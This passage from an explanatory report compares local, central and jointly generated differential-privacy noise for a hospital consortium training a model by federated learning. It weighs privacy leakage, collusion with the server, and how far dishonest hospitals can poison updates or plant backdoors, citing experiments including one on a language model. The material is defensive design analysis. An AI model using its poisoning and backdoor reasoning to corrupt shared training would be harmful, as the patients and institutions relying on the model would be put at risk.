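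These calculations assume a steady push, which a backdoor may not need, so the consortium should also train models under simulated attack, with the same noise it plans to use. It should vary the number of dishonest hospitals, because a test at one level can mislead in either direction, as the language-model experiment showed. The simulations should include attackers who add the noise, skip it or coordinate it, since each kind defeated different detectors in the federated learning experiments.

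Privacy tests need similar care. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) describes how evaluations underestimated leakage by orders of magnitude when they used weak attacks and neglected the most vulnerable records. It supports measuring how many records an attack detects at a low false alarm rate. In the hospital example, the best possible attack with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would detect a particular hospital's participation 1.8 percent of the time. If each hospital supplied a share of the noise and 20 of them colluded, the detection rate would rise to 2.4 percent.

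The consortium should publish the results together. For the local design, it would report an ε of 4.4, a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a miss rate of 96 percent for a push of 5 and 56 percent for a push of 10, and the model's accuracy with and without an attack. All of these figures must come from the same settings, because an accuracy score from a run with little noise is misleading beside an ε that requires a lot of noise.

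### Three designs compared

The next table compares local noise, central noise and noise that the hospitals generate jointly. In the joint design, the hospitals use secure aggregation, and each one proves that it clipped its update and added its share of the noise. The table also compares the total length of the noise with a best case in which every hospital sends an update of length 1 in the same direction in every round. In that case, the updates would add up to a length of 10,000 by the end of training.

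| | Local noise | Central noise | Joint noise with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a hospital's exact update | nobody | the server | nobody |
| ε if 20 other hospitals collude with the server | 4.4 | no protection | 5.0 |
| ε if all 99 others collude with the server | 4.4 | no protection | 92 |
| ε if others collude but the server is honest | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 if they keep their shares secret, otherwise as above |
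| Longest malicious change per hospital and round | 316 with a length check, 5 to 10 with averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Total length of the noise (best-case signal: 10,000) | 31,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| What a detector can inspect | noisy updates | exact updates | only the combined result |
| Main cost | lost accuracy | trust in the server | computing the proofs |

Local noise is a poor choice for this consortium. The noise would be three times as long as the best-case signal, and dishonest hospitals would have more influence than in either of the other designs. Local noise would make more sense with a simpler question or with far more participants, since the honest signal grows faster than the noise as more join.

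Central noise is the best choice if the hospitals already trust somebody to run the server, such as a public health agency that holds similar records. The agency could compare exact updates and remove suspicious ones before adding the noise. It would need a filter that does not invalidate the privacy proof. The hospitals would also have no protection if the agency misused its access or lost control of the server.

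If no such organisation exists, I would choose joint noise. With only 1,000 parameters to train, the proofs should be fast enough, although they would be far too slow for a large language model. The design's main weakness is that a server can surround one hospital with fake participants and subtract their noise, which is how ε reaches 92. A consortium of hospitals can guard against this more easily than an app with millions of anonymous users, because each member can check that the others are real. The hospitals would also have to either give up inspecting individual updates or compare them inside the cryptographic protocol, which would add further overhead.

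### Does this make every useful system look unsafe?

An engineer could fairly object that this kind of analysis would lead people to reject systems that work. By the calculation above, five dishonest hospitals among 100 remove the guarantee completely, and most systems accurate enough to be useful would do no better. Real attacks often do much less damage than the worst case allows. In the test by Waheed and colleagues, 67 poisoned examples almost never produced a working backdoor at ε = 1, although the group privacy bound did not rule one out.

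As with the diabetes count, this estimate is pessimistic partly because the arithmetic is crude. If the consortium kept only the single pair ε = 4.4 and δ = 0.00001, it could promise only that one dishonest hospital would raise a 1 percent chance to no more than 80 percent. The formula for Gaussian noise lowers that limit to 9 percent for the same system. An organisation should therefore keep the full description of its noise and convert it to a single ε only for the summary.

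The consortium must also choose the value of m, and it can justify a small one. Hospitals have licences, contracts and reputations to lose, so it may be reasonable to plan for one or two dishonest members. The operator of an app that anybody can join has no such grounds and should plan for many fake accounts. Even when the worst-case figures look bad, they are useful because they show how much the result depends on m. The chance of the bad outcome is at most 37 percent with two dishonest hospitals and at most 75 percent with three.

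The report should also include measured attack success, but this cannot replace the worst-case limit because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The private models that seemed to resist adversarial examples failed as soon as researchers tried a different attack. Good results against strong known attacks may be enough for a model that sorts holiday photographs. If a model decides which patients a doctor sees first, the consortium should publish the 9 percent limit beside the success rate of the best attack it could devise, and explain why it expects no more than one hospital to be dishonest.
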